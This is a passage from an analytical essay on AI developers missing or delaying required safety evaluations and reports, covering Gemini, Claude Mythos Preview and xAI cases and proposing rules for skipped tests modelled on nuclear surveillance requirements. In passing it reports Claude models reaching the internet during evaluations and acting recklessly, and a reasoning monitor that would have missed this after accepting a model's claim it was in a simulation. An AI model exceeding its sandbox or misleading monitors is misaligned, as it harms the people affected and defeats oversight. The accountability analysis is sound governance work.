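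On 28 April, more than a month after the release, Google updated the card with a 17-page document on specific evaluations. According to TIME, Google concluded in the document that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in fields including hacking.

Nobody disputes these dates, but whether they amount to a breach depends on what counts as a release and when the report was due. Google can argue that an experimental model did not yet count as a release. That argument is weak, because anyone could use the model and Google was advertising it as its most capable yet. Google can also argue that it kept the White House and Seoul promises, though late, since they set no deadline. This fits the wording better, but it makes the promises much less useful, because a report published three weeks after a model becomes available can't help people decide whether to use it in the meantime.

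The late report doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. The company has said it ran its development and assurance evaluations before the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have finished but decided to withhold the results until the model was available to all Google users. The delay fits either explanation. Users were safer if Google had finished testing, but then it also had less excuse for publishing nothing on launch day.

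Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK government's AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute. When Fortune asked in April whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google didn't answer. The first model card did not mention outside testing, and the 28 April update mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and with other experts, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. But the institute did not get access until after the public release.

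PauseAI claims that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and explicitly broke its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The second claim is better supported, because when PauseAI's chronology ended in June, Google had still not said whether any government was involved, although reporters had asked directly. The Seoul text is weaker on testing by governments. It commits companies only to considering the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", so giving the institute late access did not by itself break the commitment.

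The case also shows why a test and its report should be separate items in a developer's rules. If Heron's developer finishes every test on Monday, launches on Tuesday and publishes the results three weeks later, it has completed the tests on time but published the report late. The remedy is to publish sooner, since repeating the tests wouldn't help. A similar delay could now lead to a fine under SB 53.

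### Gemini 3 Deep Think: earlier results reused

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google promises, in its Frontier Safety Framework, to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher was writing about the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex.

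The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing and the jump in scores that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model all along, which is plausible but unproven. If Gallagher is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluations.

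Whether the underlying model is the same may matter less than both sides suggest. Suppose Heron passed its break-in test when it had one hour to work on each network, and its developer then gives it ten. The weights are the same, but Heron now has time for an attack that takes five hours. The old test is little guide to how it will do with the extra time. The criterion in the wording Gallagher quotes is a material increase in performance, and a model can improve a great deal without new weights.

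Google could fairly reply that abstract puzzles have little to do with biological weapons, so a model might get much better at the puzzles without becoming more dangerous. Repeating months of expert studies every time a benchmark score improved would be wasteful. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short set of automated tests first, and do the slower studies only if those scores had risen. Google's additional evaluations may have been similar to these short tests.

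If Google ran the evaluations on the updated model before 12 February, it probably did what its framework required. If it ran them afterwards, or on the older model, it missed a required step. Gallagher quotes a promise to carry out evaluations, while the Midas Project had asked whether Google had published any. Google's statement implies that the tests came before the launch but gives no date, results or model version, so a breach has not been proven. Google could settle most of the dispute by publishing all three.

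### Claude Mythos Preview: a dispute over the trigger

Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. On 7 April, it announced the model and published an assessment of the model's alignment risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an analysis on LessWrong, argues that the company probably owed the public a discussion of those risks earlier.

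When Anthropic publicly deployed a "significantly more capable" model, section 3.1 of the policy required it to discuss how the model affected the latest Risk Report. For an internally deployed model, Anthropic had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that the model was "in-scope", meaning that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". In-scope models included, at a minimum, any model Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

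Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, to find and fix security flaws, and extended access to more than forty other organisations. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks by 7 April. Anthropic never offered the model to the general public.

| Duty | If Anthropic was late | If Anthropic was not late |
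|---|---|---|
| Publish a discussion on public deployment | Giving the launch partners access was a public deployment, so the discussion was due weeks before 7 April. | "Public" means open to ordinary members of the public, so the partners' access did not count. |
| Publish a discussion within 30 days of finding an internal model in scope | Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview was in scope between 24 February and 8 March. | Anthropic made the determination later, or never made it. |

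The best evidence for the first breach is in Anthropic's system card, which quotes the duty that applies on release and then states that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. This implies that the company thought the duty applied to a release that was not public. The LessWrong author sees no principled reason to count access for the forty additional organisations as a release but not the launch partners' earlier access.

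A commenter on the post disagreed, saying he thought "public deployment" naturally meant that the public could use the model, and that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card or from plans for a wider release. Another commenter replied that Anthropic should not get the benefit of the doubt, because it keeps making ambiguous commitments and then interpreting them as narrowly as possible.

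The ordinary meaning of "public" favours Anthropic, but its own system card counts against it. On balance, the claim of a breach is reasonable but not established. The claim would be much stronger if Anthropic had defined "public deployment" to include any use outside the company.

The case that Anthropic broke the 30-day rule is weaker. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview may have been in scope if "significant" describes the increase over earlier models, but probably wasn't if the added risk must be large in absolute terms. The LessWrong author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and got the answer that the case for a breach was strong, but the author was less convinced.

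Whichever reading is right, the rule had a serious gap, because the 30 days ran from when Anthropic determined that a model was in scope, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. A developer that used a model internally in February and didn't decide until June that it was in scope could publish in July and still be on time. The author proposes requiring Anthropic to decide whether a model is in scope before deploying it internally, since sabotage inside the company is one of the risks at issue.

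Anthropic has changed the policy since then. Version 3.1, published on 2 April, changed the baseline for judging an internal model's risks from public models to models in a prior Risk Report. Anthropic's summary of that version lists two main clarifications and smaller edits "for style and clarity", without specifically mentioning this change. Version 3.3, in force from 26 May, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models", but Anthropic's summary doesn't connect this to Mythos Preview. The revision may mean that Anthropic also found the clause unsatisfactory, but it can't show what the policy required of the company in March.

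The LessWrong author considers the dispute close to nitpicking, with little effect on catastrophic risk, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. That seems fair, since Anthropic did publish a detailed assessment on 7 April, and the public lost a few weeks' notice while a small number of large companies used the model.

Other developers have also argued that a rule did not apply to a particular model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". The company had published a report for GPT-4o, and it promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so the description was defensible. But without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed any threshold that GPT-4o had not.

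xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Here nobody skipped the test. If the limit did apply, xAI overrode the result, and outsiders could object because they could see the score.

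### Why companies that disclose more look worse

Ranking these companies by their known failures would be a mistake, because it would penalize honesty like that of Anthropic's 2024 review. If one developer misses four steps in a year and discloses them all, while another misses twenty and outsiders discover only two, the first will have twice as many failures on record.

Missing documents are also easier to notice than missing tests, because people outside the company can see that a model card is absent on launch day but not that a tester ran out of time. Outsiders raised the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Mythos Preview by comparing public documents with public dates. The evidence about unfinished work inside a company came from Anthropic itself and, for the Indian test, from people who had worked at OpenAI.

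The people who look for breaches also choose their targets. PauseAI and the Midas Project want stronger rules, so they have good reason to publicise failures, while hardly anyone reports that a developer completed every test on time. The known cases are therefore evidence of how steps get missed, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Weak points in the release process

Several of the disputes began with an unclear trigger. Sensible people can disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable" or shows "a material increase in performance", and the person who decides often wants the release to go ahead. The LessWrong author usefully suggests defining "public deployment" so that several disinterested observers would reach the same conclusion about any given case. A developer could test a draft rule this way by asking five colleagues to apply it separately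 to ten past releases. If they disagree about three of the ten, the wording needs more work.

Limited releases also fell outside the rules, or at least the company could argue that they did. Bing's users in India, the public who tried an "experimental" Gemini and the launch partners for Mythos Preview were all outside the company that had built the model they used. The simplest remedy is to count any use by outsiders as a release. But this would also cover external evaluators, who need the model to test it, so they would need an exception. The exception should be limited to people whose only purpose is testing, because almost any early customer can call itself a tester.

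The duties were also scattered. Google's promises about Gemini 2.5 Pro came from the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and its own framework. Suppose a release at Heron's developer involves twelve duties in five documents, and staff have an independent 97 per cent chance of remembering each one. They would forget at least one in about 31 per cent of releases. A single list would make forgetting much less likely. Staff would also have to write down whether each duty applies, so they could settle arguments over a word like "public" before the launch.

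A list of required steps does little good unless someone has the job of stopping a launch when a step is incomplete. Microsoft controlled Bing, so it could offer GPT-4 to users without waiting for the safety board. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but an executive responsible for a whole policy may not check every release against every clause. Heron's developer could name one person for each launch and give that person control over the release. The launch software could block outside access to Heron until each step had a result or a signed waiver. An executive could still order an engineer to bypass the software, but would have to do so deliberately and leave a record of the order.

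## What to do when a required step was skipped

A complete list of required steps, enforced by software, will prevent many omissions but not all. A tester may record a result against the wrong version of Heron, or an engineer may tick off a step she expects to finish that evening and then forget it. How the developer should respond to an omission depends mainly on whether anyone outside the company has the model yet.

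### A gap found before release

Suppose a tester notices on Monday evening that nobody has run the break-in test on Heron, which is due to launch on Tuesday. Whoever controls the release should block it straight away. The team can then spend an hour or two checking whether the test ran under another name. If it didn't, they should run it, which takes six days. If they can't run it within a reasonable time, they can apply for a waiver on the usual terms. Noticing too late is not a good reason for a waiver, because every forgotten test would then qualify.

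At about $1.3 million a day, six days of delay cost $8 million, so managers will look for something quicker. They might suggest a limited launch or a shorter test. Launching to a tenth of the customers while the test runs is still a release without a required step, and a criminal needs only one account to misuse the model. A one-day test on eight networks instead of fifty could support an application for a waiver, but it can't replace the full test, because a limit of two break-ins in fifty means little for a sample of eight.

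Before the launch, somebody should also check whether other steps were skipped. If staff missed the test because they copied the checklist from an older model, they may have missed other steps for the same reason.

### A gap found after release

Suppose nobody notices the skipped step until nine days after launch, when an engineer looks for the break-in result and can't find it. By then the developer can only shorten the exposure. The table lists the tasks in order, with deadlines a developer could adopt in advance, though some tasks overlap. The developer should tell the board on the first day.

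| Task | What Heron's developer does | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what is missing | Finds out whether the test never ran, ran on another version, or ran but went unrecorded, and preserves the logs | 4 hours |
| Limit exposure | Stops adding customers and features, then decides whether to restrict existing ones | 24 hours |
| Run the step | Tests the version of Heron that customers have | 7 days |
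| Decide about the model | Keeps, restricts or withdraws Heron, treating a missing result as a fail | The day of the result, or day 7 |
| Inform | Tells the board, and regulators where the law requires it | 24 hours for the board |
| Search | Checks every other release still in use for the same gap | 14 days |
| Correct the cause | Changes whatever let the launch go ahead | 30 days |
| Publish | Adds the omission and the late result to the system card | 30 days |

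The developer first has to establish what is missing, because the remedy depends on it. If testers ran the test on a copy of Heron from a week before launch, the developer has to find out what changed in that week. If they ran it on the right version but forgot to file the result, the developer only needs to find the record.

Some limits cause so little disruption that the developer can impose them before anyone has estimated the risk. It can stop accepting new customers, stop letting existing ones retrain Heron, and postpone any plan to publish the weights. A company that has practised this can act quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to get a key to its models, including Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filter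 off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, although the access had been open for several weeks.

### The nuclear rule for a missed test

Nuclear power has a detailed rule for this situation. Operators must test a plant's safety equipment at set intervals, and they sometimes discover while the reactor is running that they missed a test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model operating rules for each main reactor design. In its *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse plants, Surveillance Requirement (SR) 3.0.3 covers missed tests.

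Under the NRC's specifications, failing to run a test on time counts by default as failing to meet the operating condition that the test supports, just as a failed test does. A test is "performed" once somebody has carried it out, but "met" only if the equipment satisfies the acceptance criteria, which closely matches the difference between a completion requirement and a result requirement. A known fault counts as a failure even if nobody has run the test.

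SR 3.0.3 relaxes the default when operators discover that they have missed a test. They then have 24 hours, or the normal interval between tests if that is longer, to run the test before they must declare the condition not met. They may use this delay only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. If they take more than 24 hours, they must also evaluate and manage the risk. If time runs out or the equipment fails the test, they must immediately declare the condition not met and begin the prescribed response.

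One of these tests checks that the control rods, which shut the reactor down, can move freely. Suppose a plant runs it every 92 days. A general 25 per cent allowance means the test is late only after day 115. If staff discover on day 120 that nobody has run it, the delay period ends on day 212, but the NRC expects them to run the test at the first reasonable opportunity. If they find that a rod is inoperable, they have one hour to confirm that the reactor still has enough shutdown margin, or to start adding boron to restore it. They have six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby.

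Under an older NRC text, operators had 24 hours or the normal test interval, whichever was shorter, to make up a missed test, so the same plant would have had one day. According to the NRC's record of a proposal to lengthen this period, operators would need to apply for regulatory relief less often. In return, they would analyse the most important missed tests quantitatively and document every miss for the NRC to review.

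Heron's developer could copy much of this. It would set a deadline for the skipped step, and a result still missing by then would have the same consequences as a fail. Otherwise a team that expected a bad result would have a reason to work slowly. The developer should write the grace period into its rules beforehand, because adding one after a step has been skipped amounts to waiving the requirement without approval.

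### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC allows the delay partly because the equipment will most likely pass any of these tests. A valve that has passed forty monthly tests will probably pass the next one, but Heron has never taken the break-in test. In its explanation of SR 3.0.3, the NRC asks for much stronger evidence when nobody has ever run a test. Operators then need a rigorous evaluation, based on objective evidence, that gives high confidence in the equipment.

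The NRC also doesn't accept an inference from the performance of similar equipment, which rules out the most natural defence of an untested model, that Heron resembles Egret and Egret passed. The NRC's example of a reasonable expectation involves a relay contact that staff left out of a test. The contact might have passed the same test before, or a different test might have covered it. For Heron, the nearest equivalent would be a good result for the same version on a closely related test. By this standard, many skipped AI tests wouldn't qualify for a delay, and the developer would have to restrict the model at once.

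Reactor engineers can also estimate the risk better than AI developers can. They have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers have only a few models to learn from, each different from the last. An AI model's failures are harder to predict because the model may detect that it is being tested, and because people may try thousands of different ways to manipulate it.

A reactor is also harder to pause than a hosted model. Shutting down a reactor carries its own risks, which the NRC tells operators to consider when they decide how soon to run a missed test. A developer can restrict a hosted model in minutes and lift the restriction just as quickly, so it has less excuse for waiting, though a sudden withdrawal could hurt hospital defenders who rely on Heron. SR 3.0.3 also lets a plant move to its next operating stage with a missed test outstanding. A developer shouldn't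 copy that provision, because a model's next stage may be public release.

Finally, nuclear plant operators know that inspectors may check their work. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), inspectors sample at least 30 maintenance and surveillance tests a year at most sites. AI developers do not yet face comparable routine inspection.

### Whether to restrict the model while the test runs

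During the late test, the developer has to decide whether customers can go on using Heron as before. Let *p* be the chance that Heron would fail the missing test, *h* the average daily harm from leaving it unrestricted if it would fail, and *c* the daily cost of restricting it. The developer should restrict Heron if

*p* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose it could switch off Heron's network tools for everyone except vetted defenders, at a cost of $150,000 a day in refunds and lost sales. Its staff estimate that *p* is 0.05 and *h* is $4 million. The expected harm is $200,000 a day, which is more than the cost, so it should switch the tools off. The break-even value of *p* is *c* divided by *h*, or 0.0375. If the only option were to withdraw Heron completely, at about $1.3 million a day, the break-even value would be about a third.

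This assumes that the restriction prevents all of the harm. If criminals could still do 40 per cent of it without the network tools, the restriction would save only $120,000 a day and wouldn't be worth its cost. The developer would need a restriction that prevented at least three-quarters of the harm.

The estimate of *p* is the least reliable number in the calculation, so the developer should use the probability-weighted average of its possible values rather than the most likely one. Suppose staff see a nine-in-ten chance that *p* is 2 per cent, which is below the break-even point, and a one-in-ten chance that Heron's new way of using tools has made the old safeguards useless, in which case *p* would be 40 per cent. The average is 5.8 per cent, which is above the break-even point, so they should restrict the model.

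The reason a test was skipped is also evidence about whether the model would have failed it. Suppose that 5 per cent of models like Heron would fail, and that teams whose models would fail are three times as likely to skip the test, because they have seen warning signs. Then about 14 per cent of the models whose test was skipped would fail. If the test was skipped because the laboratory flooded, the developer learns nothing about Heron from the omission, but it should worry if a manager cancelled the test the day after a poor trial run.

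If the harm comes from rare disasters, nine days without an incident since launch is little evidence that the model is safe. A one-in-25,000 daily chance of $100 billion in damage averages $4 million a day, but nine days would almost certainly pass without any damage.

As with a waiver, the person who estimates *p* and *h* should not be responsible for the launch date. If nobody can defend an estimate within 24 hours, the developer should restrict the model. Leaving an unsound model unrestricted does nearly 27 times as much harm as restricting a sound one, which costs $150,000 a day. While the model is restricted, the developer should be willing to pay up to $150,000 for each day cut from the testing.

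### When the developer has published the weights

The calculation is useful only if the developer runs Heron on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can copy the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. The developer can't switch off those copies or count them. It can take down its own download page, ask other sites to delete the files, warn likely victims and release a safer version. But criminals who already have a copy that works for them have no reason to switch to the safer version.

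The developer therefore has to do the calculation before release. If unsafe copies would cause $4 million of harm a day for a year, the total would be about $1.5 billion. Waiting six days for the break-in test costs $8 million, so the wait is worthwhile if the model has more than roughly a half per cent chance of failing. The developer can reasonably allow itself a short period to run a forgotten test on a hosted model, but it should allow none for published weights.

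### What the late result settles

Testers should run the late test on exactly what customers have been using, including the screening and the standing instructions. If engineers tightened the screening on the tenth day, a pass for the new version doesn't show whether the version used for the first nine days would have passed. The testers should rebuild the launch version and test that too. If the launch version fails, staff should search the usage records for real break-ins.

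If the released version passes, the developer can lift the restriction. If it fails and the rules require a pass, the developer must withdraw Heron from public release until engineers have repaired it and it has passed a new test. The developer would not have released Heron if it had been tested on time, and a company shouldn't get a more lenient rule because it skipped the test.

Where the rules require only that an evaluation be completed, managers can choose how to respond to a fail. Withdrawing Heron would cost about $1.15 million a day more than keeping the network tools switched off. With $4 million of daily harm at stake, withdrawal is the better choice if keeping the tools off would still leave more than about 29 per cent of that harm in place.

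A late pass shows, as far as the test is reliable, that Heron was acceptable all along, but it doesn't excuse skipping the test. The developer had no result on launch day, so it took the same risk whatever the later result. If it skipped the test on twenty models that each had a 5 per cent chance of failing, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of releasing at least one that would have failed. Under the NRC's approach, a late pass brings a plant back into compliance, but every missed test still goes into the operator's corrective action programme, its system for finding and fixing the causes of problems.

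### Honest mistakes and concealment

Suppose an engineer discovers that she forgot a test, and admitting it would cost her a $10,000 bonus. If she hid it, she would lose the bonus only if somebody found out, which happens one time in five. Hiding the mistake would then cost her $2,000 on average, so the company is giving its staff a financial reason to keep quiet. It could reverse this by raising the penalty for concealment above $50,000, but it would do better to remove most of the penalty for mistakes that staff report promptly. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that fines companies.

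Concealment also deserves a heavier penalty because it does more damage. While the engineer keeps quiet, nobody restricts Heron, and the expected harm continues at $200,000 a day, or $6 million over a month. Her colleagues will also have to recheck every other result she recorded.

If every reported omission went unpunished, however, a manager could skip a test on purpose, launch, and report it the next day. Prompt reporting should count in that manager's favour, but the omission was still deliberate. Investigators therefore need to find out who knew the step was due, when they knew, and whom they told. They should also check whether steps have been skipped repeatedly. The NRC expects missed tests to be infrequent and does not intend the delay period to be used routinely to extend the test schedule.

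### Reporting the omission, and Anthropic's procedure

Management should tell the board about the gap before the late result arrives, because the board may want a stricter limit than management has chosen. Whether the developer must also tell a regulator depends on the law. A missed test may not count as a safety incident, but if Heron's system card claims that all required evaluations were complete, the developer has to correct the card. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A company that doesn't look for skipped steps therefore has fewer to report, unless the law also requires it to look.

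Anthropic's current written procedure for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report a breach anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate action if the report is right, document the findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation.

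The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones. If Anthropic confirms a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and "may provide public notice".

Anthropic published a separate policy on these reports in December 2025. In that version, reports about the officer went to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Involving a board member therefore looks like an improvement. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, credited Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system. It also hoped Anthropic would publish how often staff use the system and what happens to their reports.

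Staff have reasons to be wary of internal channels. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This helps explain why an engineer might want to stay anonymous. It doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most people report internally first, including 75 per cent of those whose cases succeeded in 2021.

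The procedure has a gap when a skipped test is run late and the model passes. Suppose Heron's developer used the same wording, and an engineer reported the missing break-in test. If Heron then passed, managers could conclude that the omission had posed no material safety risk. The board might not hear about it for three months, and the public might never find out. It would be better for the company to notify the board promptly whenever it confirms that a required step was skipped. It would also be better for the procedure to say that the company "must", rather than "may", notify the public, while allowing it to withhold details that would help an attacker.

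Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. If a step was skipped because the officer judged that it didn't apply, staff would do better to report the omission to someone else.

The roughly yearly outside review of procedure gives another chance to find a skipped step, provided the reviewers compare the list of required steps with the actual results. Even if they found every gap, a step skipped at a random time would go unnoticed for about six months on average. Other reviews assess substance. METR (2026), for example, examined the reasoning about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Such a review can expose a weak argument that a procedural review might overlook, but it may not reveal that nobody ran a test.

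### Searching for the same gap elsewhere

The cause of a skipped step has often affected other models too. Anthropic found the three real-world intrusions it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later said the search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

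Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident before the wider search, though some press coverage implied otherwise.

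The search found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. However, its designers knew about the four when they built it, so it may be worse at finding incidents that look different.

A misconfigured test environment caused these incidents, not a skipped test, but a developer that has skipped a test can search in a similar way. Heron's developer should compare the list of every model version its servers have offered to customers with the stored test results. Asking team leaders which tests they had missed would mostly reveal the ones they already knew about. The developer should also check the other tests that the same staff or software handled.

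### Correcting the cause

Anthropic disclosed a longer-lasting failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

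Although the missing item here was a safeguard rather than an evaluation, the cause is instructive. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers received no record of the suspicious requests, so no one who relied on the logs could have noticed that the blocking was off. The system that monitors a safeguard should have its own setting, so that turning off the safeguard does not also turn off the monitoring.

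To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, 378 came from deliberate red teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

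That conclusion is plausible, but the sample of 30 is small. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job as a red teamer with one of the vendors, so one would expect to find an attacker in the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one in twenty of those transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have contained none about one time in five. A few people could have read all 378 in a few days.

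According to The Next Web, Anthropic also raised its February assessment of this risk from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered these platforms. It added that the discovery made it more likely that similar unknown problems exist.

The best corrections don't depend on staff remembering to be careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls that will stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Heron's launch software could likewise check that every result belongs to the exact version being released, since staff would probably forget an emailed reminder to use the checklist within a month.

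The developer should then test the correction against the original failure. Anthropic did this with its monitoring of AI agents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour seen in the cybersecurity incidents. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because it also accepted Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation. Heron's developer could delete the break-in result in a rehearsal and check whether the software stops the launch.

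### Publishing what happened

A first notice should give the facts and dates but leave out the cause until someone has investigated it, because a company that publishes quickly may have to correct itself. In July, Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation found biased reasoning and recklessness, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. METR is now investigating the incidents independently, under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and staff.

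The developer should also keep the original notice available beside the corrected one. When METR updated its review of the February Risk Report, it published the original assessment alongside the new one and directed readers to the original.

Openness can improve a company's reputation even when the news is bad. Zvi had been sceptical of Anthropic's periodic reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he wrote that he had been wrong, because the August report revealed alarming things that the company did not have to disclose. His opinion of Anthropic improved moderately, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. If regulators and customers react similarly, developers will have less reason to hide skipped steps.

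A notice for Heron could be short.

> We released Heron on 15 March without running our simulated break-in test, which our rules require before any release. An engineer discovered this on 24 March. We told our board that evening and switched off Heron's network tools for all customers except vetted defenders. From 25 to 30 March, testers outside the model team ran the test on the version we had released and broke into one of fifty networks. Our limit is two, so we restored the tools on 31 March. We missed the test because we had copied Heron's checklist from an older model that had no network tools. We checked our eleven other models in use and found that one, Egret Mini, also had no result. Its network tools will stay off until we have tested it. Our launch software now blocks any version without a result or a signed waiver.
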